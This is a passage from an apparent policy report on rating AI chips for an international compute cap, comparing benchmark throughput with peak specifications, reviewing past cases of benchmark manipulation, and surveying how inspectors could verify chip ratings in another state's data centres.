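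Even a file format can give one side an advantage. AMD points out that tasks that start from a partly trained model are harder for companies whose framework differs from the reference, because they must first convert the saved parameters. The Llama 3.1 8B task avoids this by starting from random parameters.

If each side may tune freely, as in MLPerf's closed division, the test also measures the skill of its engineers. Ding and colleagues warn that a win on a public leaderboard often comes from comparing a well-tuned system with one left at its default settings. They also found a threefold gap between two tuned frameworks, so careful tuning on both sides doesn't remove the problem. If two treaty parties used the same chip but each ran a different one of those frameworks, the throughput rule would count one party's chip as equal to three of the other's.

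Sharing code reduces this effect. In the June 2026 training round, ten partner companies got results on AMD's chips within 6% of AMD's own, according to AMD (2026). MLPerf also lets companies borrow each other's training settings during the review period, so a lucky or expensive search for settings gives no lasting advantage. A treaty could go further and let each side submit a faster program for the other side's chip. American engineers would then have a reason to get high scores from Ascend chips, and AI agents that can write a training framework in days would make the work cheaper. The engineers would need access to Ascend chips and documentation, which Huawei might refuse.

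Someone also has to write the reference version of each task. For MLPerf, company staff do much of this work. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* credits task-force chairs from Nvidia and Krai with a text-to-video task, and staff from Dell and AMD with an image-recognition task. Before a task enters the suite, an advisory board reviews the proposal, and the working groups seek opinions from outside the competing companies. A joint task force could use the same procedure and include Huawei's engineers from the beginning.

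### Cluster size and renewal

A larger cluster finishes sooner, but each chip usually contributes less. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* that, in the June 2026 round, 256 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 to its target in 27.6 minutes and 8,192 took 2.02 minutes. With 32 times as many chips, the job ran only 13.7 times as fast, so each chip contributed about 43% as much.

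The ratio between chips also changes with cluster size. The older GB200 took 33.4 minutes in the smaller cluster and 3.34 in the larger one. One GB300 was therefore worth 1.21 GB200s in the smaller cluster and 1.65 in the larger. A treaty that used the larger size would let an owner of GB200s hold over a third more chips than one that used the smaller size.

Runs of a few minutes exaggerate the efficiency lost as a cluster grows, because a fixed task split across a huge cluster leaves each chip very little to do. Vera Rubin kept more than 97% of its efficiency when Nvidia increased the cluster from 256 chips to 1,024. Negotiators could test at the cluster size developers commonly use, or lengthen the task as the cluster grows.

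Benchmark tasks also become outdated. Only one of the seven tasks in version 5.0 of MLPerf Training, fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, was still in version 6.1, three rounds later. The others covered older models such as BERT and Stable Diffusion, or older versions of a task. Keeping them would have encouraged companies to tune for work that few customers still needed. But replacing a task ends its series of comparable results, and some companies don't enter the new task at first. In November 2025, only Nvidia entered FLUX.1, the replacement for Stable Diffusion.

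MLPerf's timetable for a new task begins 28 weeks before companies submit results. The organisers fix the model with 20 weeks left, finish the code with 16 left and allow no corrections in the last four. They add at most two tasks per round and prefer one or none. MLPerf holds two rounds a year, and a treaty could adopt its timetable unchanged. Inspectors could run the old and new tasks side by side for a round and phase in the new rate, so that the number of chips each side may hold doesn't change suddenly.

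### Turning several results into one rate

A treaty with several tasks would need to combine their results into one number. NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre, faced the same problem when it bought machines and used a measure called Sustained System Performance (SSP). Kramer explains the method in a draft dissertation. Each test has a fixed number of operations, counted once on a reference machine. Then

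rate per processor = reference operations ÷ (processors used × seconds taken)

SSP = average rate per processor × processors in the whole system

Like model FLOP, this count excludes recomputation. The method of counting attention doesn't affect the ratio between the two chips' rates on any single task, because both rates use the same count. Kramer treats a test run on a different number of processors as a different test. When a system changes, such as through an upgrade, its SSP is recalculated for the new period.

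SSP leaves open how much weight each test gets and which average to use. Kramer would base the weights on how much time users spent on each kind of work in the past or on how much the centre has allocated to it. The average can be an arithmetic or a geometric mean.

McCalpin (2003), in *Composite Metrics for System Throughput in HPC*, argues that the only right way to average performance across a mixed job is a weighted harmonic mean, which is the total work divided by the total time. A computer spends time on each part of the job, so a combined score must add up times, not speeds. Under any other average, a chip could keep raising its score, without diminishing returns, by getting faster at something that already takes almost no time.

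The roofline limits for the Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B300 show how much this matters. Suppose both chips reached those limits in prefill and in decode with 50 tokens processed together, and the job splits its operations equally between the two stages.

| | 950DT (TFLOP/s) | B300 (TFLOP/s) | 950DTs per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| Decode | 400 | 800 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 700 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
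| Geometric mean | 632 | 1,897 | 3.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 571 | 1,358 | 2.4 |

With a cap of one million B300s, the same test results would allow China 3.8 million 950DTs by the arithmetic mean and 2.4 million by the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean gives the exchange rate at which both sides would finish the same job in the same time. For 4,000 trillion operations in each stage, a 950DT needs 4 seconds for prefill and 10 for decode, or 14 in total. A B300 needs 0.9 and 5, or 5.9 in total, and 14 ÷ 5.9 is 2.4. As the B300's prefill time approached zero, this rate would rise only to 2.8, while the rate from the arithmetic mean would grow without limit.

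The choice of average matters less when the ratios are similar across tasks. For the seven Vera Rubin ratios above, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.57, 1.56 and 1.55.

McCalpin's argument doesn't determine what the mix of work should be. The harmonic mean would give 3.5 950DTs per B300 if 90% of the operations were in prefill, and 2.0 if 90% were in decode. In his own example, which used illustrative figures, a cluster outscored a large shared-memory machine 45 to 23 when programs sent long messages between processors, but lost 21 to 13 when they sent short ones.

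McCalpin also estimated scores from a machine's design by adding the time for arithmetic at peak speed to the time for reading memory. After he fitted the model to 939 published results of a standard benchmark, its estimates had a typical error of 16%. At 250 operations per byte, one B300 equals 2.8 Ascend 950DTs by this method and 2.0 by the roofline. The results differ because the roofline assumes that a chip computes and reads memory at the same time, while McCalpin's model assumes that it does one after the other. Real chips fall in between, so the parties to a treaty could fit such a formula to test results once and then apply it without further tests, much as US officials did with the weights in APP.

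### Linpack's two figures

The list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers gives two speeds for each machine, Rmax and Rpeak. Indiana University's *In high-performance computing, what are Rmax and Rpeak?* explains that Rmax is the highest speed the machine achieved on Linpack and Rpeak is its theoretical peak. Readers can compare the two to see how much of its peak each machine reached.

Kramer notes that Linpack results follow peak performance very closely, while many real applications' performance does not follow Linpack. An exchange rate based on Linpack would therefore probably be close to the peak-based one, and would not settle the dispute between the two rules. A treaty would also need a version of Linpack for lower-precision arithmetic, since Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and AI chips do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer.

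A treaty could still benefit from listing both peak and achieved speeds. If a chip ran faster in a test than its declared peak, the parties would know that the declared figure was too low. They could base the cap on peak performance and publish achieved speeds beside it, which would show whether the software gap was closing and give them evidence for renegotiating the rate.

### Benchmarks that record the whole run

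An MLPerf score is a single time or speed and doesn't show why one system was slower than another. CCL-Bench, from Ding and colleagues, instead requires a trace of the run, which records the start and end of every operation and every exchange of data on each chip. Contributors also supply the scripts that launched the run. Anyone with the trace can calculate new measures without running the job again.

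This would help with the counting disputes described earlier, because negotiators could recalculate old results if they decided to leave out start-up time or count attention differently. Inspectors could also see whether a slow Ascend run had spent its time on communication, on waiting or on a matrix multiplication that took twice as long as the same operation in a microbenchmark. A slow step might still have an innocent explanation, but inspectors could ask the system's owner about that specific step.

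Traces also show why a treaty shouldn't rely on a single sign of good tuning. Engineers usually try to overlap computation and communication, but Ding and colleagues found configurations with more overlap but longer training steps, because the settings that increased the overlap also made the chips exchange more data.

CCL-Bench includes an AI agent that searches for faster settings and records each attempt. An inspector could use these records to check how hard a side had tried, but only for the attempts that side chose to record. Contributors can dispute an entry by submitting their own trace, and they can see others' raw traces for a workload only after contributing one. Two governments might accept a similar exchange more readily than a one-sided disclosure, although a detailed trace would reveal much about how each company's software works.

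Ding and colleagues tested Nvidia's A100 and Google's TPU v6e, not Ascend. Before negotiators could use the method, Huawei's profiling tools would have to produce traces that record the same events, and the American side would need a way to check that the traces were genuine.

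## Records of manipulated performance tests

Companies have manipulated tests of graphics cards, phones and processors, usually to get a high score. Under a compute cap, they could benefit from a low score instead, which makes two other cases more relevant. Volkswagen manipulated tests to get a low pollution reading, and Nvidia openly slowed its graphics cards on one kind of work. The methods that exposed inflated scores would be much less useful for detecting an understated rating, because a chip can score low without doing anything unusual.

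### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

3DMark03 rated graphics cards by how fast they drew game-like scenes. In May 2003 its developer, Futuremark, concluded that Nvidia's drivers, the software that passes a program's commands to the graphics chip, recognised the test and did less work than it required. Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003) describes eight ways the drivers detected the test. In one scene, the drivers cut off the sky just beyond the view of the test's fixed camera. They also replaced the small program that drew water with a faster one, which produced a similar but not identical picture and more than doubled the early frame rate on some systems.

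Members of Futuremark's testing programme found this using a developer version that let them move the camera off its usual path, where the sky ended abruptly. Futuremark then made trivial changes to the test's code, such as swapping two registers, without changing the work the cards had to do. The drivers no longer detected the test, and the score of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra fell from 5,806 to 4,679, while that of a card from its rival ATI fell by 1.9%.

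Nvidia's score fell by 19.4%, not the 24.1% Futuremark reported, which is how far the drivers had raised the score above 4,679. Both percentages would matter under a cap, because an owner whose chips were rated 19.4% too low could hold 24.1% more of them.

Futuremark released a patched test, but in a joint press release with Nvidia about ten days after the audit, it backed away from the accusation of cheating (The Register, 2003). A later Nvidia driver made the same optimisations work again on the patched version. According to Tom's Hardware, the driver raised the 5900 Ultra's score from 4,729 to 5,715.

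Graphics companies helped fund 3DMark through the testing programme, which Nvidia had left before the audit. Futuremark denied that the audit was revenge for Nvidia's departure. A treaty's testing body would face similar suspicions if either government could withdraw its funding.

### Phones with a faster mode for tests

In September 2018 the testing company UL (2018), which by then owned 3DMark, removed four Huawei and Honor phones from its rankings. The website AnandTech had reported suspicious scores, and UL checked three of the phones with a version of the test that neither the public nor manufacturers could get. The phones scored up to 47% higher on the public version, although the tests were identical, so UL concluded that the phones recognised the app by name.

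*UL Delists Huawei Devices Due To Inaccurate Benchmarks* (Frumusanu, 2018) reports that the Huawei phones normally limited their power use to about 4 to 4.5 watts in 3D work but lifted the limit for a list of named benchmarks. Huawei promised to let users turn on the faster mode themselves. UL and Huawei said in a joint statement that the scores would return once all users could do so (Android Authority, 2018).

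UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) reports another case, in which two phones scored up to 24% higher on the public test than on a renamed private copy. According to Android Authority, the manufacturer replied that its benchmarks "simply reflect what the hardware can achieve" with cooling and performance features fully on.

That defence is weak when a customer wants to know how a phone normally runs, but inspectors enforcing a compute cap would want to know what the hardware can achieve. UL requires a device to run the benchmark as it would any other application, so a treaty that copied UL's rule would rate a chip in its slower everyday mode. The US export rule that rated a computer in its fastest mode would suit a cap better. Negotiators would still have to say how long a chip must keep up that speed, since UL Solutions measured surface temperatures above 50°C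 on the REDMAGIC phones.

### SPEC and Intel's compiler

SPEC, an industry consortium, publishes test results for processors running sets of ordinary programs. In February 2024 it added a notice to thousands of results obtained with an Intel compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the chip. One such result is SPEC's *Lenovo Global Technology ThinkSystem SR860 V3* (2023). SPEC ruled that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one test, which converts documents from one format to another. SPEC stopped publishing new results obtained this way but kept the old ones for reference.

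ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) found SPEC's notice on results from the 2022 version of Intel's compiler but not on those from version 2023.2.3. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* raised the count of flagged results to over 2,500 and compared two Intel processors with almost the same core design. The newer processor, which ran at a higher clock speed and used the newer compiler, was faster on nine of ten tests but clearly slower on the tenth, which was the test in SPEC's notice.

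ServeTheHome put the effect on the overall score at less than 10%. The overall score is the geometric mean of ten tests, so doubling the speed on one test raises it by only about 7%. A treaty that tested chips on several tasks would limit the effect of manipulation in the same way, unless a party slowed its chips on every task.

SPEC didn't say in its notice who discovered the optimisation. ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC and Intel had settled the matter some time earlier, because the notice appeared only after Intel had removed the optimisation.

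The ruling depends on a distinction between optimisations that help many programs and those that help only the test, and MLPerf's rules and audits depend on similar ones. Under a cap, however, an owner could choose whichever released compiler gave the lower score. A reviewer would find nothing to object to, because customers had used both versions.

### A name check in Nvidia's AI software

Software for AI chips can also treat a program differently because of its name, although nobody has shown that Nvidia intended this to deceive anyone. In December 2025 the blogger maknee, in *Maybe consider putting "cutlass" in your CUDA/Triton kernels*, examined reports that some 8-bit kernels gained 100 to 150 TFLOP/s when their names included the word "cutlass". CUTLASS is Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication. When one of Nvidia's compilers finds the word in a kernel's name, it chooses and orders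 the chip's instructions differently.

To measure the effect, maknee overwrote the word inside the compiler so that it could no longer match any kernel's name. One example program became 20% slower. Many others changed speed by 1% or less, and some ran faster without the special treatment. The programs still passed checks on their output.

An owner who wanted a low rating could slow a kernel by renaming it, without changing its calculation. A reviewer who read only the source code could miss the cause, because the slowdown comes from a closed-source compiler. An inspector can counter this by testing the kernel under several names and counting the fastest result.

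### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned on full emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) announced the case in September 2015. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* covers four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, so the software had been in use for years.

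The regulators' tests had not exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed emissions from cars in use in 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports high emissions from both older and newer cars, which used different technologies to remove nitrogen oxides. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

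Volkswagen's cars emitted less in the test than in normal use, just as a chip owner trying to stay under a cap would want the chip to run slower when tested. But Volkswagen still needed emission controls good enough to pass, and the cars really did run cleaner during the test, much as a phone with a hidden fast mode really does run faster. A chip owner who wanted a low speed would not need the hardware to do anything well.

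### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has shown that a manufacturer can halve a chip's speed on one task without changing the hardware. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning coins by running the same calculation repeatedly. To keep cards available for gamers, Nvidia launched a separate line of processors for miners and announced that the drivers for its RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

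Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports that the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software had to authenticate one another. The limiter still failed in several ways.

Within a day of the announcement, the owner of an early RTX 3060 had mined other currencies at full speed, because the limiter recognised only Ethereum (Tom's Hardware, *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*). In March Nvidia mistakenly released a development driver without the full limiter. Notebookcheck reported that this driver raised the card's speed from 25 million calculations per second to between 45 and 50 million. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies kept circulating. The card accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature, and the driver had no expiry date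 (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

Outsiders also recovered the speed without Nvidia's help. One mining program reached 70% of full speed on cards with Nvidia's mining limiter. Another later reached 100% on an RTX 3080 Ti, raising the card's speed from 85–88 million to 117 million calculations per second (PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked for the RTX 3080*). Before the second program, miners could use a card's full capacity only by mining two currencies at once.

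Nvidia removed its RTX 30-series mining limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. The new driver's release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that a driver update alone raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to over 103 million calculations per second on a currency that uses nearly the same calculation as Ethereum did.

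Nvidia announced the limiter in advance, so it wasn't cheating. But a party to a treaty could use the same method in secret. It could have its chips rated with one driver and install another after the inspectors left.

### What gaps of this size would be worth under a cap

If the correct exchange rate is 2 Ascend chips per Nvidia chip and the cap is one million Nvidia chips or their equivalent, China could hold 2 million Ascend chips. The table shows how many it could hold if the Ascend's measured rating were too low by the same factor as in some of these cases.

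| Case | Higher speed or score ÷ lower | Ascend chips allowed (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia drivers on 3DMark03 | 1.24 | 2.48 |
| RTX 3080 Ti, new driver and old | 1.37 | 2.75 |
| Huawei phones, largest difference | 1.47 | 2.94 |
| RTX 3060, with and without full limiter | 1.8–2.0 | 3.6–4.0 |

The figures only illustrate the scale, because they measure graphics scores and mining speeds rather than AI throughput. They are still well above the roughly 10% error that chance alone could introduce into a ratio of two MLPerf scores.

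### Why a low score needs no trick

Suppose a chip does a task at 200 TFLOP/s with the best software yet written for it. If its owner finds a faster way to do the whole task and scores 250, the chip really can deliver 250. Otherwise, to score 250 the owner must skip part of the work, substitute an easier task or misreport the result. Each of these leaves evidence, such as a missing piece of sky in a graphics test or compiler code that works only on the benchmark.

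To score 160, the owner can run one of many slower programs that do the task correctly, and the output will pass every check. A low score can also result from honest work, if engineers choose a cautious setting, use an older kernel or divide the model badly among the chips. The MI355X first ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at a tiny fraction of its later speed, although AMD's engineers were not trying to get a poor result.

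A treaty could forbid software that recognises the test and slows the chip down. Volkswagen's software and Nvidia's limiter would both break such a rule, and a reviewer with the code could prove it. The rule wouldn't cover an owner who withheld its best kernels from the test. Forbidding that is hard because the treaty would have to require an optimisation that the other side may not know exists.

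As with published training runs, one fast result on the agreed task is enough to disprove a lower rating, but slow results cannot confirm a low rating, however many there are.

### Which methods would expose a low score

Checking the output would do little to expose a deliberately slow program, because its output is complete. The free camera revealed the manipulation in 3DMark03 because Nvidia's drivers had left out part of the picture.

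Renaming the test would expose a chip that slows down when it recognises the official program, because the renamed test would run faster. UL found phones that did the opposite and ran the public test faster. Renaming fails if the owner installs slow software for the whole visit. UL tested phones running the same software as customers' phones, but a government under inspection might supply the software itself.

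Changing the workload exposed Nvidia's limiter because Nvidia had to slow mining without slowing games. The owner of a data centre under inspection has no such constraint and could slow every workload. Microbenchmarks would make that risky, since a chip that normally multiplies matrices at about 80% of peak would look odd at 40%. A careful cheat would therefore keep individual operations fast and add delays between them, in communication or in waiting for the next kernel, where immature software also loses time.

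Inspectors could also run two jobs at once, as the miners did. If total throughput rises well above that of the official test alone, the chip had capacity to spare. This would raise the minimum estimate of what the chip can do, but it wouldn't show whether the owner had held the capacity back or failed to use it.

The method used to catch Volkswagen would work best for chips. If a chip trains or serves the agreed model faster in ordinary use than it did in the test, its rating is too low. The owner can defeat this check only by running slow software all the time, which gives up the computing power it was trying to hide. Access is harder to get, however, because measuring ordinary work in another country's data centre requires inspection procedures that both governments accept, whereas researchers can borrow a car and measure it themselves.

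Leaked software would be strong evidence too. Anyone with an RTX 3060 could run the driver Nvidia released by mistake and see the result, without trusting whoever passed it on. Anyone with an Ascend chip could test a leaked fast program in the same way. A country would have to install hidden software in many data centres to benefit from it on a large scale, and each data centre would add people who could leak it.

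Miners had the cards and a reason to look for missing speed, since an RTX 3060 without the mining limit could earn about $5 a day in March 2021, by Smith's estimate. Under a treaty, the people with the most Ascend chips would mostly benefit from a low rating. American engineers would have a reason to look for missing speed, but they would have few Ascend chips.

Futuremark argued that cheating is easier to catch in a purpose-built benchmark than in a commercial game, because proving it in a game usually requires source code that the developer won't share. Futuremark sold benchmarks, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the argument also applies to AI models. If inspectors held the code for a reference workload, they could rename, alter and rerun it, which they couldn't do with a company's private model.

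### Gaps in the record

These records include only discovered cases, which probably overrepresent crude methods. Software that recognizes a test by its name is easy to expose once a tester thinks of renaming the test. Nobody knows how many subtler manipulations went unnoticed, so these cases can't show how often companies cheat or what share of cheats testers catch.

None of the recorded cases involves a manufacturer secretly getting a low speed rating for a chip. That is weak evidence that it would not happen, because customers pay for speed and manufacturers have rarely had a reason to hide it. Export controls do give them a reason, but the controls have mostly relied on figures calculated from the chip's design, and slow software can't lower those figures.

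Companies are also easier to investigate than governments. UL and the West Virginia researchers could test products that were already on sale, and the EPA could act against Volkswagen under American law. A government could keep its best software secret, restrict who handles the chips and punish anyone who talked. But it would risk more than a place in a ranking, because the other side could leave the treaty if it proved the deception.

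## Checking a measured rating in another state's data centre

To prove that a rating is too low, a government would need evidence from inside the data centre that holds the chips. Inspectors would examine and count the hardware under a peak-based rule. A throughput-based rule would also require them to measure how fast the chips can run an AI model, using software and settings that the host supplies.

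### Inspecting for peak performance

Inspectors checking a peak rating would

1. pick sample chips at random from the racks
2. open a few and count the arithmetic units on the die
3. run a microbenchmark on the others to count the working units
4. measure the clock frequency
5. time a large matrix multiplication
6. count the chips in the building

A host that chose the sample itself could offer only slow chips, since Huawei sells Ascend 950s of several speeds under one name. Choosing the sample at random prevents this with little effort. If a tenth of the chips are a faster version than declared, a random sample of 44 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip in a hundred is faster, the same chance requires a sample of 459, but much less capacity is hidden.

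In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest establishing the chips' peak by comparing them with known reference chips or, for more precision, by removing a chip's layers and scanning them. They would not rely on the manufacturer's word alone, because the manufacturer might collude with the inspected party, especially if both are in the same country.

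The host could easily misreport the clock frequency. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the server can reset or forge a GPU's counters. Inspectors could instead use their own stopwatch to time a long chain of operations, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each operation takes a known number of cycles, they can calculate the frequency from the total time. The host could still run the chip slowly during the visit, so the rating should use the highest frequency the design allows.

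The timed multiplication checks whether the design figure is too low. Monfared and colleagues send the GPU two pseudorandom matrices, so the answer cannot have been computed in advance, and check the result with random combinations of its rows and columns. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 1.1 trillion operations, but a check of this kind needs only about 400 million. A result of only 60% of the declared peak proves nothing, because the host may have lowered the power limit.

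In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They think this could start immediately if governments agreed on access. The count would miss chips in undeclared data centres, whether the treaty used peak specifications or delivered throughput.

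### Witnessing a run

The most direct way to check delivered throughput is to watch the agreed reference workload run. Inspectors pick the chips, the host loads its software, and the inspectors time the run and check the output. But the host can influence this result in many more ways than it can influence a peak rating.

| What the host controls | Effect on a peak rating | Effect on a throughput rating |
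|---|---|---|
| Software version | None, if inspectors count units with their own program | Older or slower kernels lower it, with correct output |
| Clock and power settings | None, if the rating uses the highest clock the design allows | A lower limit slows the run |
| Choice of chips | Slower versions lower it, unless inspectors choose | The same, and weaker memory lowers it too |
| Network configuration | None | Slower links or badly placed chips add waiting time |

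Suppose an older kernel, a cautious power limit, a poor network setting and some background programs each slow a chip by 10%. The chip then runs at 0.9⁴, or 66%, of its usual speed, and its owner can hold 52% more chips under the same limit.

### Inferring throughput from operating records

Inspectors could avoid a staged test by dividing the work a data centre has done by the chip-hours it used. Baker and colleagues describe a similar calculation, which they call compute accounting. They use it to check for undeclared work:

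chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak performance per hour × assumed MFU)

A hypothetical developer declares a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ model FLOP on 20,000 chips over 30 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 400 TFLOP/s. By these records, each delivered an average of 69 TFLOP/s, an MFU of 17%. But if the chips can reach 30%, the declared run needed only 8.3 million chip-hours, and the developer could have used the other 42% for something else without changing the records.

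The calculation needs an MFU from a separate source. If inspectors take the MFU from the same records, undeclared work makes the chips look slow, so the host can do the secret work and also get a lower rating. The records could realistically be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its computing power for inference while its whole facility is training one model.

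Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical sensors, because utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%. They list estimating the best achievable MFU as an open research problem. Most of the verification literature does not address this problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Its tables include on-site inspectors, chip registries, re-running declared workloads and limits on a chip's operations per second, but no procedure for establishing how much useful work a chip delivers. The proposals are mostly meant to check what known chips are doing, but a throughput-based exchange rate depends on what they could do.

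### Lower bounds and upper bounds

For a given task and number format,

fastest measured speed ≤ best possible speed ≤ peak performance

A measured speed is a lower bound on a chip's throughput, because better software may exist or appear later. The peak specification is an upper bound, provided inspectors have found the chip's highest clock speed and every unit the owner could switch on.

Monfared and colleagues' timing test is one-sided. The GPU passes if its average time per task is at most 1 ÷ λ, where λ is the lowest rate the tester will accept. This works when the GPU's owner wants to pass. Under a cap, however, the owner would prefer the GPU to look slow, and the test puts no upper bound on how fast it could have run.

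The further apart the two bounds are, the more the parties can dispute. Huawei's engineers reached about 80% of peak when multiplying matrices on a 910C, so the bounds for that operation were only a factor of 1.25 apart. For chip B in the earlier example, which delivered 200 TFLOP/s from a peak of 800, they are a factor of 4 apart. If the cap allows one million of chip A, each delivering 400 TFLOP/s, the owner of chip B could hold 2 million chips if they were rated at their measured speed, but only 500,000 if inspectors assumed they might reach their peak.

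Baker and colleagues handle the same uncertainty by assuming a high MFU, so that a host cannot gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than estimated. In a throughput-based treaty, this would mean rating each chip above its measured speed. If inspectors assumed an MFU of 100% for both countries' chips, they would be rating the chips by peak specifications.

### Raising the lower bound

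Inspectors can reduce the dispute by showing that the chips can run faster. They could use the exchange suggested for benchmarks, in which each side submits a faster program for the other's chips. But if American engineers ran their program in a Chinese data centre, the host could copy it and use it to speed up all its chips, so the American side might prefer to accept a low rating.

Baker and colleagues suggest a version of this for compute accounting, in which the verifier helps an honest but inefficient host to reach the assumed MFU. They acknowledge that this is technology transfer, but think payment could make it more acceptable. They also think the possible gain is limited, because training runs commonly reach around 50% of peak already. That figure is too high for the large sparse models described earlier, which reached about 20% and so could in principle improve fivefold.

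A state can test purchased or seized chips in its own laboratory without giving the code to the host. It also controls the clock, power, software and choice of task. The US government has already obtained Ascend chips. However, a few chips cannot reproduce the network of a large cluster, and the host could object that the tested chips were a faster version than the ones it uses. Both sides could reduce that objection by jointly taking sample chips from the data centre and testing them in a third country.

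Like published results, prices can show that a rating is too low. Suppose a company rents chips at $2 an hour each and sells tokens at $0.40 per million. To cover the rent, each chip must produce 5 million tokens an hour, or about 1,400 per second. If the treaty rates the chip at 900 tokens per second on a similar model, either the company is losing money or the rating is too low. Prices are weaker evidence than a test, because a company may sell at a loss to win customers, and subsidies or chip shortages can change the rent.

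Continuous measurement makes a staged slowdown harder. Baker and colleagues would measure at random times, or so often that a host could not practically slow down before each measurement. However, the sensors tested so far do not measure useful work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter alone puts only a weak limit on hidden computation, because the energy used per operation depends on things the host controls, such as the number format. They therefore use the chip's published peak as the upper limit on the computation it could have done. Re-running the declared work under known conditions greatly narrows the uncertainty, but a meter still responds to every operation, including recomputation, which model FLOP exclude.

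Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a current sensor to tell training from declared inference on an Nvidia H200, usually within seconds. The method compares the chip with recordings of permitted work made on the operator's own hardware, so it can fail if those recordings are incomplete or the operator tampers with them. It doesn't measure how fast the chip works, but a sensor like this could still be useful after a chip has been rated. Baker and colleagues note that a new algorithm that raises MFU might change a chip's physical signature, and inspectors could treat such a change as a reason to test again.

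Counting operations inside the chip would be more precise. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has such counters but considers them weak against a determined adversary, because they are accessible through the chip's firmware and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Secure counters still need research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely. Secure counters would also count recomputation unless someone checked what each operation was for.

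Inspectors could also learn of cheating from staff, who may be harder to control than counters. Baker and colleagues observe that large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, and propose protected channels for staff to report false declarations. The engineers who write a company's kernels would know, for example, if inspectors had tested last year's version.

### Secrecy and expertise

Any inspection of a working data centre could expose secrets. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. Under a peak rule, the main secret at risk is the chip's layout, which a laboratory sees when it scans the die. Checking throughput could also expose the design of a private model and the kernels that make it run fast. Inspectors could protect the model by using a public reference workload, but Huawei,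 DeepSeek and Nvidia would still have reasons to hide their kernels.

The usual reply is to have equipment examine the secrets instead of foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart, and Baker and colleagues, discuss re-running part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order". Another option is Confidential Computing, a set of chip features that keep data encrypted while a program runs, but Monfared and colleagues report that researchers have broken Nvidia's version cheaply. For physical sensors, Baker and colleagues suggest copying the practice of nuclear inspectors, who read their instruments on site under the owner's supervision. The owner could open a random sample of the instruments to check for unauthorised functions.

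These replies were mainly designed to show that a declared program really ran. They help less with a throughput rating, because inspectors who cannot read a kernel cannot tell whether someone deliberately slowed it. Baker and colleagues mention that a host might submit two versions of its code, one that is easy to check and one that runs at the original speed, so the verifier could compare their outputs. Matching outputs would show that the fast version does the same work, but not that it is the fastest the host has.

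A peak inspection needs experts who can open chips, read their layout and write microbenchmarks. Such experts are scarce. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. A throughput inspection needs the same experts plus engineers who can tune large models on both CUDA and CANN. Few people outside Huawei and its partners know CANN that well, so an international inspectorate would have to borrow staff from the companies it was inspecting or spend years training its own.

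### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union spent more than a decade arguing over a limit that depended on a disputed measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. The Americans estimated Soviet yields from the strength of seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada.

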